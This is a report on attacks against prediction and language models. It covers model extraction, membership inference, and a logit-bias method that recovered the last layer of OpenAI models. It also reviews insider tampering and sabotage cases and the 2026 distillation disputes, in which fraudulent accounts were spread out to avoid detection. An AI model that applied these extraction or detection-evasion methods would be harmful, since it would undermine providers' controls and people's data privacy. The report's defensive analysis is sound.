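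According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, Pearce and Landers used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that got past the live filter. The filter scored each word and treated a message as spam if its total was too low, so an attacker could look for words that raised the total. Their copy did not have to be as good as the original for this to work.

The flaw also has an entry in MITRE's public register of software vulnerabilities, *CVE-2019-20634*, which covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019. The entry rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, with a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. That reasonably describes the leaked scores, but the entry also gives the attacker's goal as delivering malicious emails, which the filter's main purpose is to stop. Someone who ranked flaws by this rating alone could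 easily underestimate what an attacker can do with a copy.

Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues (2020) describe a similar danger in lending in *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models Deployed in the Government*. In their hypothetical example, a malicious broker queries a loan-risk model until he knows its thresholds, then uses them to offer lower rates. If the lender's website for brokers showed "11%" next to Dana's refusal, it would give brokers the same kind of data that Proofpoint's headers gave Pearce and Landers. A broker could then build a copy of the model and continue testing on that. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that such preparation is hard to counter because some of it happens offline.

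### Finding out whose data trained a model

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested a different attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They uploaded data to Google's and Amazon's commercial training services, then used the resulting models' scores to try to tell which records had been in the training data. The attacker already had the person's complete record, including its correct label.

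The method resembles the membership inference on Patrick Hall's list. The attacker trains *shadow models*, which imitate the target, on similar data and, if possible, with the same service. The attacker then uses their scores to train another model to tell training records from other records, and applies it to the target's score for the person in question.

One set of target models sorted shoppers into 100 types by which of 600 products they had bought. When the attack identified a record as part of the training data, it was right 94% of the time for a typical shopper type in Google's model, and 74% of the time in Amazon's with default settings. Half of the tested records came from the training data, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The table below shows the attack's results against several models trained by Google's service.

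| Data | Classes | Model's accuracy on training data | Model's accuracy on new data | How often the attack was right about a record it identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Shoppers | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shoppers | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Hospital stays in Texas | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Census income | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

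The attack worked best on models that were much more accurate on their training data than on new data, and on models with many classes. The census model is the most like the lender's because it predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a short list of personal facts. The attack on it did no better than guessing. This is reassuring for the lender, but only about this attack, and only if its model is about as accurate on new borrowers as on those in its training data.

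An outsider has most to gain when the people in the training data all share a fact they would want kept private, such as a bankruptcy or, in Shokri and colleagues' example, a particular disease. A blackmailer or an insurer might pay to know who was in the data. A competitor has less to gain. It could check which of its own customers had also borrowed from the lender, but only if it had their records in the form the lender used. The credit bureau might have a legitimate reason to try the attack if it suspected the lender of training on data that their contract did not allow it to use.

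Shokri and colleagues trained between 10 and 100 shadow models for each target, but *ML-Leaks* (2018) reports very similar results with only one. An attacker with no data can invent records and keep the ones that the target scores confidently. In the shopping example, about 90% of the records this attack identified were in the training data, though it found only about half of the training records. It used 30,000 invented records and an average of 156 queries for each, or about 4.7 million queries in total.

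### One layer of a language model

Large language models have far too many parameters for any of these methods to recover, but Carlini and colleagues showed that a customer could still extract the last layer of some commercial models. A language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word) by scoring every token in its vocabulary. The last layer calculates these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of hidden numbers by a table of weights, W.

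Suppose a model computes scores for 100,000 tokens from 2,048 hidden numbers. After 2,048 sufficiently varied prompts, every further set of 100,000 scores is a weighted sum of earlier sets. An attacker who counts the prompts needed to reach that point learns the model's width, which is how many hidden numbers it uses. With full sets of scores, the attacker can also recover W, the matrix that turns hidden numbers into scores, except for a mixing of its columns that can't be determined from the scores.

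OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four tokens at a time until all four appeared in the top five beside a reference token. From the returned probabilities, they could calculate each token's original score relative to the reference token's, and they repeated this for other tokens.

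Researchers recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not do it. OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed the widths, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One possible defense, preventing customers from adjusting scores and seeing probabilities in the same query, makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

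A rival could not run a language model with only its last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of their attack and no obvious way to extend it to other layers. They left open whether such attacks are a greater threat than distillation, which copies a model's behaviour instead of its parameters. The more useful lesson for the lender may be that an attack can depend on a feature that looks harmless. A page that showed Dana how her score would change if she earned £1,000 more would help her, but a rival could use it to collect equations.

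### Attacks that nobody was trying to stop

Tramèr and colleagues and Shokri and colleagues attacked models that they had trained themselves, while Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's approval. Their results show what a customer could do and how little it could cost, but not how often customers do it or why, since nobody in these tests was trying to undercut a competitor or get a loan by fraud. Providers' records might not answer those questions either, because a query sent to copy a model can look the same as one sent for its prediction. Evidence about motives has to come from real disputes, such as those over distillation by rivals.

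The tests also provide little evidence about how well attacks work against a provider that is watching for them. Some of the traffic would have been easy to notice. The attack on BigML's credit model sent 1,150 queries in under 11 minutes, and the one on ada's last layer may have needed up to 20 million. Providers could monitor for such patterns or limit queries, but an attacker could then use more accounts and take longer. Carlini and colleagues report that attackers can often get around proposed detection methods, but they did not run their own attack against a provider that was trying to detect it.

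Copying the lender's model would be harder in one respect than copying a model on BigML. The researchers could send BigML any input they liked, but every query to the lender is a loan application with a name, a payslip and a credit bureau record. The most useful applications for solving the equations might describe people who don't exist. A loan broker could avoid this problem by recording the lender's answers to real clients. The broker couldn't choose the clients' incomes or debts, and would probably need many more answers to build a good copy, but the applications would look normal.

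## Recorded cases of insiders

Court files, regulators' orders and company statements describe insiders who, unlike researchers testing their own models, stood to gain from an attack. The fullest record concerns Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that uses models to forecast the prices of shares and other securities. It trades on those forecasts, much as the lender uses its model's scores to approve or refuse loans.

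### Protected code and open parameters

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the case of Two Sigma, an investment firm, in an order of 16 January 2025. The firm kept its models' code in a protected file but kept the parameters of its machine-learning models in a database that many employees could write to. Protecting the code alone does little good in such a system. For example, if a lender's program reads its cut-off from a database, anyone who can change the stored value from 8% to 12% can change the lender's decisions without touching the program.

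Between November 2021 and August 2023, one modeller changed the parameters of fourteen models already in use, setting many of the parameters to zero. Employees had warned of the underlying problem since March 2019, 32 months before he began. *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints*, by Carlton Fields, treats the order as a lesson for any firm whose employees can access the models behind its investments.

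Some funds gained over $400 million more than they would have without the changes, and others made about $165 million less. Two Sigma had given its clients slightly higher figures in October 2023, $450 million and $170 million. Zuckerman and Chung (2023) reported in *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* that the funds that gained included some in which the firm's executives and employees invested. Clients bore most of the losses. Although the gains exceeded the losses, this would still be an attack on integrity by NIST's definition, because the models no longer did what the firm intended.

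### What the decorrelation parameters did

The modeller changed parameters that controlled *decorrelation*, which removes from a model's forecast whatever the firm's other models already predict. An investment firm may run many models at once, and a new one is useful only if it adds something to the others.

A simplified version, with invented figures, shows the effect. Let r be the new model's raw forecast for a share, c the part that existing models already predict, and λ the decorrelation parameter. The model's output is

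r − λc

Suppose the existing models forecast that a share will rise by 2.0% and the new model's raw forecast is 2.3%. Then c is 2.0, and the new information adds 0.3 percentage points. The firm buys $1 million of the share for each percentage point that a model forecasts, so it already holds $2 million because of the existing models. The share then rises by 2%.

| λ | New model's output | Extra shares bought | Profit credited to new model | Firm's total holding |
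|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | $0.3 million | $6,000 | $2.3 million |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | $1.3 million | $26,000 | $3.3 million |
| 0 | 2.3% | $2.3 million | $46,000 | $4.3 million |

Setting λ to zero makes the new model look almost eight times as profitable, although it provides no more new information about the share. Of the $46,000, $40,000 comes from repeating a forecast that the firm already had. If the firm believes that decorrelation is still on, it will credit the whole sum to the new model and may pay the modeller accordingly. The SEC later alleged that this happened. *Quant developer allegedly duped firm*, in Investment Executive, quotes the SEC's claim that the firm credited the models with "substantially more alpha not captured by the firm's other models". Alpha is the return an investor earns beyond that of the market as a whole.

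The last column shows the harm to clients. The firm meant to hold $2.3 million of the share but holds $4.3 million. If the share falls by 2%, clients lose $86,000 rather than $46,000. Two Sigma's real calculation is presumably far more elaborate, but doubling up on forecasts this way can make some funds richer and others poorer, depending on which forecasts prove right.

### Tickets and correlations

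In 2022 Two Sigma introduced a procedure that called for employees to file a ticket, an entry in a log of requested changes, before altering a live model's parameters. Employees kept their write access, so a modeller could still change the parameters without filing a ticket. The procedure therefore depended on the honesty of the people it was meant to control. A manager could also mistake an empty log for proof that nothing had changed.

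The firm eventually discovered the changes by monitoring its models' forecasts. Zuckerman and Chung report that in the summer of 2023, executives noticed that some of the models were more correlated than expected, and traced the unexpected correlations to the modeller. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, and is 0 for unrelated forecasts and 1 for forecasts that rise and fall exactly in step.

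In the simplified version, suppose the existing forecast has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2 percentage points across many shares. The new information has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated to the existing forecast. With λ at 1, the correlation between the two models' outputs is 0. With λ at 0, it is

2 / √(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.97

Even with λ at 0.5, it is about 0.89. A change this large is easy to see, provided somebody compares the models after release as well as before.

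This check works only for tampering that makes models resemble each other. It would miss a modeller who increased one model's forecasts without bringing them closer to another model's. It also caught the changes only 21 months after they began. A program that compared each stored parameter with its approved value could have detected them within a day.

Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money. It also agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC's order was against the firm, for leaving a known weakness unfixed and failing to supervise the modeller.

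### The charges against Jian Wu

On 11 September 2025, US authorities brought criminal and civil cases against Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises the civil complaint, which alleges that Wu told the firm his models made unique forecasts when his secret changes had caused them to effectively replicate those of other models. The SEC is seeking repayment of his gains with interest, a penalty, and a court order barring him from working for an investment adviser.

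Wu was charged with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, also alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that he secretly tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform once the firm approved and released them. It further alleges that when Two Sigma uncovered the scheme, he altered the parameters again to hide what he had done. If he altered them again, the values that investigators found in the database were not necessarily those that had produced the trades, and investigators would have needed a reliable history of each parameter to reconstruct the earlier values.

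Prosecutors say that the firm rewarded Wu with inflated pay of about $23 million and that he spent part of it on an apartment in Manhattan. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that Wu had listed his pay in a court petition as $4.2 million in 2020, $2.8 million in 2021 and $23 million in 2022. The eightfold rise in one year fits the alleged motive, but it doesn't show how much he would have earned if the decorrelation parameters had not been changed.

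In that petition, which he filed in December 2023, almost two years before the charges, Wu denied responsibility for the losses. He asked a New York court to make Two Sigma name the people who had talked about him to investors and journalists, so that he could bring defamation claims. According to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*, he said that he developed models, but the portfolio management and trading group decided whether to use them and how much weight to give them. He also said that researchers regularly changed live models to fix technical problems or update data, and that no formal policy required them to get approval. He blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls", which he attributed to a feud between its two founders. Two Sigma called the defamation claim frivolous.

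The SEC found that many employees had write access and that the firm left the weakness open for years, which supports part of this account. The claim that no policy existed is harder to reconcile with the 2022 ticket procedure, though that procedure may have required employees only to log changes, not to get them approved. Someone close to the situation also told Zuckerman and Chung that Wu had only adjusted how the models were calibrated, which can be more routine than changing a model. But in the simplified version, a single calibration number determines whether a model contributes anything new, so even a small edit can have a large effect.

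Weak controls can explain how Wu was able to make the changes, but they don't answer the central allegation that he tried to hide them and misled the firm about what his models were doing. Prosecutors have yet to prove that allegation.

Wu's petition ended in 2024, the year Two Sigma fired him. West Side Spirit reported in *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) that he was a fugitive when the authorities announced the charges in September 2025, and that prosecutors also sought forfeiture of the apartment. The allegations against him were unproven.

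### A grievance at ByteDance

An insider with a grievance may want a model to fail. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and accused him of maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It confirmed this publicly in October, after online rumours that he had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said these figures were greatly exaggerated and the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models.

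In November 2024 ByteDance sued an intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company said he had written and altered code to disrupt his team's training runs that June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. It also complained that he had blamed other interns, so he evidently disputed its account.

Almost everything known about this case, including the motive, comes from the employer, which had reasons to make the damage look small to customers but large enough in court to justify its claim. The case is still a useful example of sabotage before deployment. If an intern at the lender repeatedly spoiled the monthly retraining, the lender would keep using an old model while its engineers looked for an ordinary bug. No applicant would receive a score from the sabotaged version, and tests of the live model would not detect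 the sabotage.

### Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a former software engineer at Google, stole trade secrets about the chips, networks and software that the company uses to train and run large AI models. The theft did not disrupt Google's systems. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government) and seven counts of trade-secret theft.

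According to prosecutors, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account in 2022. Before uploading them, he copied material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese technology company and then founded another, so he had a competitor's motive as well as an insider's access.

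His lawyers argued that thousands of Google employees could open the documents, so the company had not protected them as secrets. The jury rejected this defence. Wide access also makes theft easier and leaves investigators with many possible suspects.

The conviction is strong evidence that Ding stole the documents, but weaker evidence about theft of prediction models, because the documents described a data centre and did not contain model parameters. A case closer to the lender's involves Headlands Technologies, a quantitative trading firm. ThinkAdvisor reports that a grand jury indicted Richard Ho, a former trader there, in January 2025 for allegedly stealing the firm's source code. A data scientist who copied the lender's parameter file to a laptop before joining a rival would do similar harm, and the rival would not need to query the lender's system to copy the model.

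### How the motive changes the attack

An employee who wants higher pay needs the model to stay in use and appear to do well. The alleged scheme at Two Sigma would therefore be hard to detect with a monitoring system that looks for falling profits or accuracy, since the figures the firm used to judge the models improved. A better warning sign would be an improvement that nobody can explain, particularly in a model whose author earns a bonus from it. Zuckerman and Chung's sources said that Wu was trying to improve the firm's performance, which would also have helped his career and pay, so he may have had both motives.

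Sabotage causes failed jobs and wasted computing time, which are easy to notice but hard to attribute to a saboteur because training runs also fail by accident. Someone who copies secrets may leave no trace in the model's behaviour, so the evidence is likely to be in records of file transfers and in what the employee does next. A lender that monitored only its model's accuracy could miss all of these insiders.

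Motive also affects whether pay is enough to deter an insider. Two Sigma could have reduced the temptation by basing modellers' pay on results it had measured independently. The same change would not deter an intern who was angry with his team, and it might not keep an engineer who could raise money for his own company.

### Ordinary access was enough

Researchers have imagined insiders with considerable technical skill, including a trainer who plants an undetectable backdoor that is activated with a cryptographic key. The modeller who made the changes at Two Sigma needed write access and knowledge of which number to change, but no false training rows, trigger or secret key.

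They also don't fit Patrick Hall's six attacks very well, because his insiders want particular predictions. Wu allegedly profited from the way his employer measured his models, regardless of what they predicted for any particular share. NIST's closest class is model poisoning, but that name leaves out the firm's pay system, which made the change worthwhile.

At the lender, the equivalent question is who can change the parameter file on the cloud server without a second person's approval. A security assessment can answer this by checking permissions, without attacking the model.

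### Cases that never become public

An insider case becomes public only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to a person, and reports it or takes it to court. Crude attacks are more likely to get that far. Suppose, with invented figures, that insiders carry out 100 crude attacks and 100 subtle ones. Firms discover half of the crude attacks but only 5% of the subtle ones, and a tenth of the discoveries become public. On average, the public record would then contain five crude attacks and half a subtle one, making crude attacks look ten times as common.

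No cryptographic backdoor appears in the known cases, but that is poor evidence that nobody has planted one, because such backdoors are designed to be hard to detect and are the kind least likely to appear in a court file. The cases show that insiders can cause great harm without one. This is a reason to fix simple weaknesses first, since an expert attacker could use those too.

Disclosure also depends on the kind of firm. Two Sigma had outside investors to compensate and a regulator that was already examining its management. If the changes had produced only gains, it would have had nobody to repay and less reason to write to its clients. A small private lender that caught a data scientist helping a friend get a loan might dismiss him quietly, to avoid embarrassment or because proving intent would cost more than the loan.

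The number of employees who could have made such changes but didn't is also unknown, so the lender can't use these cases to estimate the probability that one of its own staff will attack the model. The cases provide little evidence about suppliers, since all the accused worked directly for the companies concerned. Suppliers may be absent because credit bureaus and outside consultants rarely tamper with models, or because their clients are rarely able to find out.

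## Recorded cases of competitors

A competitor can profit from a rival's model by copying it or by making it perform worse. Almost all the public evidence is about copying, and most of it comes from companies that accuse others of copying their models.

### Google's planted searches

A search engine predicts which web page a user wants. By late 2010, Google suspected that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was learning from Google's predictions. eWeek's *Google* describes one clue, which involved a misspelled query. Bing had no results for it, while Google corrected the spelling and listed a Wikipedia article first. Bing later listed the same article first, but without offering the corrected spelling.

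Google then set a trap, which Search Engine Land's *Google* was the first to report:

1. Google invented about 100 queries that nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag".
2. For each one, it made a real but unrelated web page its own top result.
3. From 17 December, about 20 engineers typed the queries into Google at home and clicked the planted results. They used Microsoft's browser with the Bing toolbar switched on.
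4. By 31 December, some of the planted pages had started to appear on Bing for the same queries.

Amit Singhal of Google called Bing's results "a cheap imitation". Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, replied that the company did not copy any competitor's results, according to eWeek's *Microsoft* (2011). But Microsoft had already told Search Engine Land, in a statement that Consumerist's *Google* (2011) reprinted, that it used clickstream data from people who had opted in to programs like the toolbar. Clickstream data records the pages people visit and the links they follow. Harry Shum, the vice president in charge of Bing, said that such data was one of more than 1,000 signals in Bing's ranking and that the results matching Google's were outliers.

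Both companies could be describing the same system. When a query is a made-up word, most of Bing's signals provide no evidence, so a few clicks can decide the top result. For a common query such as "mortgage rates", the other signals provide plenty of evidence, and the clicks may hardly matter. The trap therefore showed that Google's predictions could reach Bing through users' clicks, but not how much those clicks affected Bing's ordinary results. Only a small number of the planted results appeared, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Bing VP Denies Copying Google Search Results*. Google's Matt Cutts answered that Google had found overlaps in popular queries too, though two good search engines would agree on many of those.

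### The distillation disputes of 2026

In more recent disputes, American developers of general-purpose language models accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. In its original technical sense, distillation meant training a model to match all the probabilities that a stronger model assigns. Customers can't usually see those probabilities, as the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so in practice the word now means collecting the stronger model's written answers and training on them.

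OpenAI alleged in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026 that people using accounts associated with employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed ways round its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to the agency's story in The News. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

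Eleven days after the letter, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said three Chinese competitors had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the competitors had gone through intermediaries.

| Company | Exchanges | What the queries sought | Grounds for attribution |
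|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies on political subjects | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's product plans |

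A competitor can also take Claude's grades, which is less obvious than taking its answers. A developer can have its own model write several answers, ask Claude to score them, and train the model to write more like the high-scoring ones. The model then reflects Claude's judgement without copying its sentences.

On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, it attributed about 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, to operators linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Alibaba. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. A busy programmer could easily match that rate, so a provider that looked at accounts one at a time might see nothing unusual. Anthropic had explained in its February report that the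 signs of distillation are repetitive, narrowly focused prompts across many accounts, since each prompt can look harmless alone.

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

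### How good the attribution is

Anthropic and OpenAI can see things that outsiders can't, such as who paid for an account and where its requests came from. Each company has its own logs, so their separate accusations against DeepSeek carry more weight than a single accusation would. But both compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also used its report to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic described its evidence in general terms and didn't publish the logs. That may have been sensible, since detailed logs would help future distillers avoid detection and might expose other customers.

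Anthropic probably identified the competitors more reliably than it counted their requests. It said that intermediaries mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so its counts depend on how well it separated the two. A shared payment method can link two accounts, but it doesn't show which of their requests were for training a model.

The agencies' advisory may rely on Anthropic's own observations, which weakens it as confirmation of Anthropic's account. Anthropic had said it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, and the advisory repeats two details that Anthropic had published in February: DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning, and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

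The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first version of R1. The list may cover later versions of DeepSeek's models, but it cannot be right about the original R1. The agencies include gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI distilled. OpenAI offers that model to anyone as a free download, so using it is hardly comparable to opening thousands of accounts under false names.

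China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry's reply does not settle whether particular companies used fraudulent accounts for distillation, which is possible even if the technique is common.

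The most useful independent evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an article that The Straits Times published in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers leave little doubt that researchers in China train models on American models' answers, but they are not evidence of fraudulent accounts or of anything like 28.8 million exchanges.

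*Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), from the University of Virginia institute NSDPI, describes how an outsider could also look for traces of one model's phrasing in another's answers, without needing the provider's logs. But the web now contains so much text written by language models that a model could pick up a rival's phrasing even if its developer never queried the rival.

### How much the copies were worth

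Lambert assesses the three companies in Anthropic's February report separately. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. If Moonshot AI's and MiniMax's exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, they would total between 150 and 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used 20 billion tokens of this kind. He thinks 150 billion tokens or more would be enough to improve a model meaningfully, but doubts that distillation is crucial to these companies' capabilities.

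His main technical reason is that developers now train their best models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts. The model being trained has to make these attempts itself, so a rival's answers can't replace them. He adds that answers from a stronger model sometimes make the weaker one worse, and that finding out why takes research.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several. Nobody outside the companies can settle this, because it would require training the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without.

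### Theft, breach of contract or competition

The least disputed charge is breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and a company that opens accounts under false names has probably broken other terms too. But a provider can enforce a contract only if it can identify the other party and reach it in court. Lambert notes that these restrictions are several years old and that nobody has taken action against the smaller developers who ignored them.

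Many American officials and commentators call distilling a competitor's model theft. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, is one example. It is harder to say what is taken. Linwei Ding took confidential documents from Google, whereas a distiller keeps answers that the provider chose to send, and the model's parameters never leave the provider's servers. Still, millions of answers together may reveal something the provider never meant to sell. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that no clear legal precedent settles whether distilling a competitor's model infringes its intellectual property, and Reuters states that distillation is not illegal.

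US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about the Alibaba dispute in June, which helps explain why the companies wrote to politicians. In April the White House had promised in a memorandum to explore ways of holding foreign distillers accountable, and a House committee had advanced a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amounted to theft of intellectual property. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official. The official did not say what either side counted as theft, and Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator for guidance on this.

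Others regard the practice as ordinary competition. Techdirt's *Google's Childish Response To Microsoft Using Google To Increase Bing Relevance* (2011) took this view of Bing and argued that Google should concentrate on improving its search results. The Fudan commentary accuses Americans of a double standard, since researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the well-known models Alpaca and Vicuna from GPT models' answers or users' conversations with those models. It also cites Cursor, an American coding tool whose Composer 2 model was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. That comparison is weaker, because Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2.5 openly for others to build on.

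The commentary's sharper objection is that the accusers trained on other people's work. Authors sued Anthropic for allegedly downloading about 7 million pirated books. A California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright holder, but let the claims about pirated copies proceed. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion.

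The objection weakens one argument for calling distillation theft, though it doesn't affect whether the fraudulent accounts existed. A company that defends training on books without their authors' permission can't easily argue that training on its answers is theft merely because it didn't give permission. It can still rely on the terms of use its customers accepted, since the sale of an ordinary book includes no equivalent terms.

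### From language models to loan models

A rival that copied the lender's model would have much the same motive as the distillers and would be similarly hard to detect. If it submitted 1,100 applications under 1,100 names, no single applicant would appear to apply unusually often, and the lender would have to compare applications with each other to detect the copying.

One exchange with Claude can return thousands of words of worked reasoning, which a developer can use to teach another model about many subjects, while an application to the lender returns only "approved" or "refused". But the lender's model is so much smaller that a rival might need a thousand answers to copy it instead of millions.

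A competitor would find it harder to get access to the lender's model than to a language model, though. Language-model providers want customers to sign up quickly and ask whatever they like. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that these companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Each made-up application to the lender would need false documents, and submitting them would probably be fraud, which is much more serious than breaking terms of use.

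The Bing case may be the better guide for a lender. Microsoft learned from Google's results by watching people who had agreed to share their browsing. A budgeting app whose users agree to share their emails or bank records could see which of them the lender approved and on what terms. It could train a model on real applicants' outcomes without submitting an application or forging anything. Similarly, a payment company that processes cards for many banks could learn from the transactions that each bank's fraud model declines. Whether this was allowed would depend on the company's contracts and the cardholders' consent.

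### Making a rival's model worse

Evidence of sabotage by competitors is very limited. The best-documented case of a company feeding false data to a rival's model may be Google's trap for Bing. Google's engineers, using only the access of an ordinary user, created false records of what people wanted. Microsoft collected these records, and Bing's predictions changed. This was poisoning by the usual definition, but Google did it to prove that Bing was copying its results, and the only searches known to have been affected were for made-up words that no real user would type.

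A company could use the same method against a distiller. The agencies' advisory recommends that American developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, which would make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards with a similar purpose. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published evidence that such measures have damaged a competitor's model.

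A lender that gave deliberately wrong answers to suspected rivals would risk misleading genuine applicants. Suppose 50 of its 10,000 applications come from a rival, and its detector flags 80% of those and 1% of the genuine ones. It would flag 40 of the rival's applications and about 100 genuine ones, so roughly 70% of the wrong answers would go to genuine applicants.

Financial markets offer a case with a clearer motive. In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the trader Igor Oystacher and his firm, 3Red Trading, for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade on them. The case ended in a settlement the following year. To see how spoofing could mislead a model, suppose a competitor forecasts prices from the balance of orders,

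I = (B − S) / (B + S)

where B is the number of contracts that traders are offering to buy and S the number they are offering to sell. With 100 of each, I is 0 and the model expects no change. If a spoofer adds orders to sell 300 more, I falls to (100 − 400) / 500 = −0.6, and the model forecasts a drop. Its owner sells, and the spoofer cancels the false orders and buys at the lower price.

Spoofing resembles evasion, but it misleads human traders as well as models, and a spoofer doesn't need to know or care whose model reacts. The Oystacher case is therefore evidence that regulators have pursued a trader for sending false signals to competitors, but it is only indirect evidence about attacks on prediction models.

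Sellers on online marketplaces have complained that rivals bought fake five-star reviews for them so that the marketplace would suspect them of cheating and suspend their accounts. The marketplace owns the model, and the rival needs it to work well enough to flag the fake reviews, so that the marketplace punishes the wrong seller. These complaints are hard to verify because the victim usually can't see who paid for the reviews.

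There seems to be no public case of a lender, insurer or bank poisoning a competitor's model to win its customers. Such an attack could easily go unnoticed, because the victim would see only that its model had become less accurate. Competitors may also have little reason to try it. If the victim wrongly refuses a borrower with a 5% risk of default, and five rivals are equally likely to win that borrower, the saboteur gains on average only £60 of the £300 expected profit but bears all of the legal risk. A rival that copies the model keeps the whole benefit of the copy.

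## Recorded cases of outside users

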